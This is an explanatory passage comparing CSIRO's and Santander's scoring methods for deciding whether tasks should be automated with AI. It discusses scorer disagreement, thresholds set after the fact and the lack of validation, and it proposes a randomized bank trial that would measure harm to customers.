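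The researchers tried the method on nine scientific tasks, after interviewing or observing the specialists who did them. Photographing museum specimens scored 16, the lowest, and looked suitable for automation. Five tasks scored 24 to 30, which the researchers took to mean that AI should assist, and three scored 35, which they took to mean that AI and specialists should collaborate. They set these boundaries after seeing how the scores clustered, so the trial could not show that the boundaries were correct.

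Two researchers scored each task. They gave opposite answers, such as "yes" and "no" or "high" and "low", about 20% of the time and disagreed more mildly on another 15%, even though they were colleagues who had practised together on one of the tasks and then adjusted the wording. Nobody has yet measured how often two analysts would agree on the Santander form, where differing opinions about visibility and the brand are enough to reverse the result for the call centre.

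CSIRO's method includes the worker's enjoyment, which Santander's covers only through team morale. Unlike Santander's, it has no question about customers, perhaps because work on museum specimens has no customers. Irons and colleagues also claim less for their total than Santander does. They say that an ethical reason to keep a person may rule out automation whatever the other answers are, and that using the criteria to dictate a decision "may be too simplistic". They would be content if the list made developers stop and think before automating everything.

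Neither method has a published record in real decisions. Santander's researchers mention pilots in five jurisdictions but give no results, and they say a study comparing the method's verdicts with past automation decisions is under way. They consider the main remaining test to be a panel study of several institutions over at least five years. Until then, a bank could learn a lot from a smaller trial. It could ask two analysts to score 20 teams independently, pick the teams that barely pass on trust, and send a random half of their callers to the machine. After six months, it could compare complaints, repeat calls and closed accounts, and call a sample of both groups to ask whether they got what they needed.

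The phone calls matter because the larger study is designed to detect lost knowledge, action by regulators and failures of trust, which are all harms to the bank. As at Klarna, it would miss a customer who gave up on a dispute, and the method's decision would be counted as correct.
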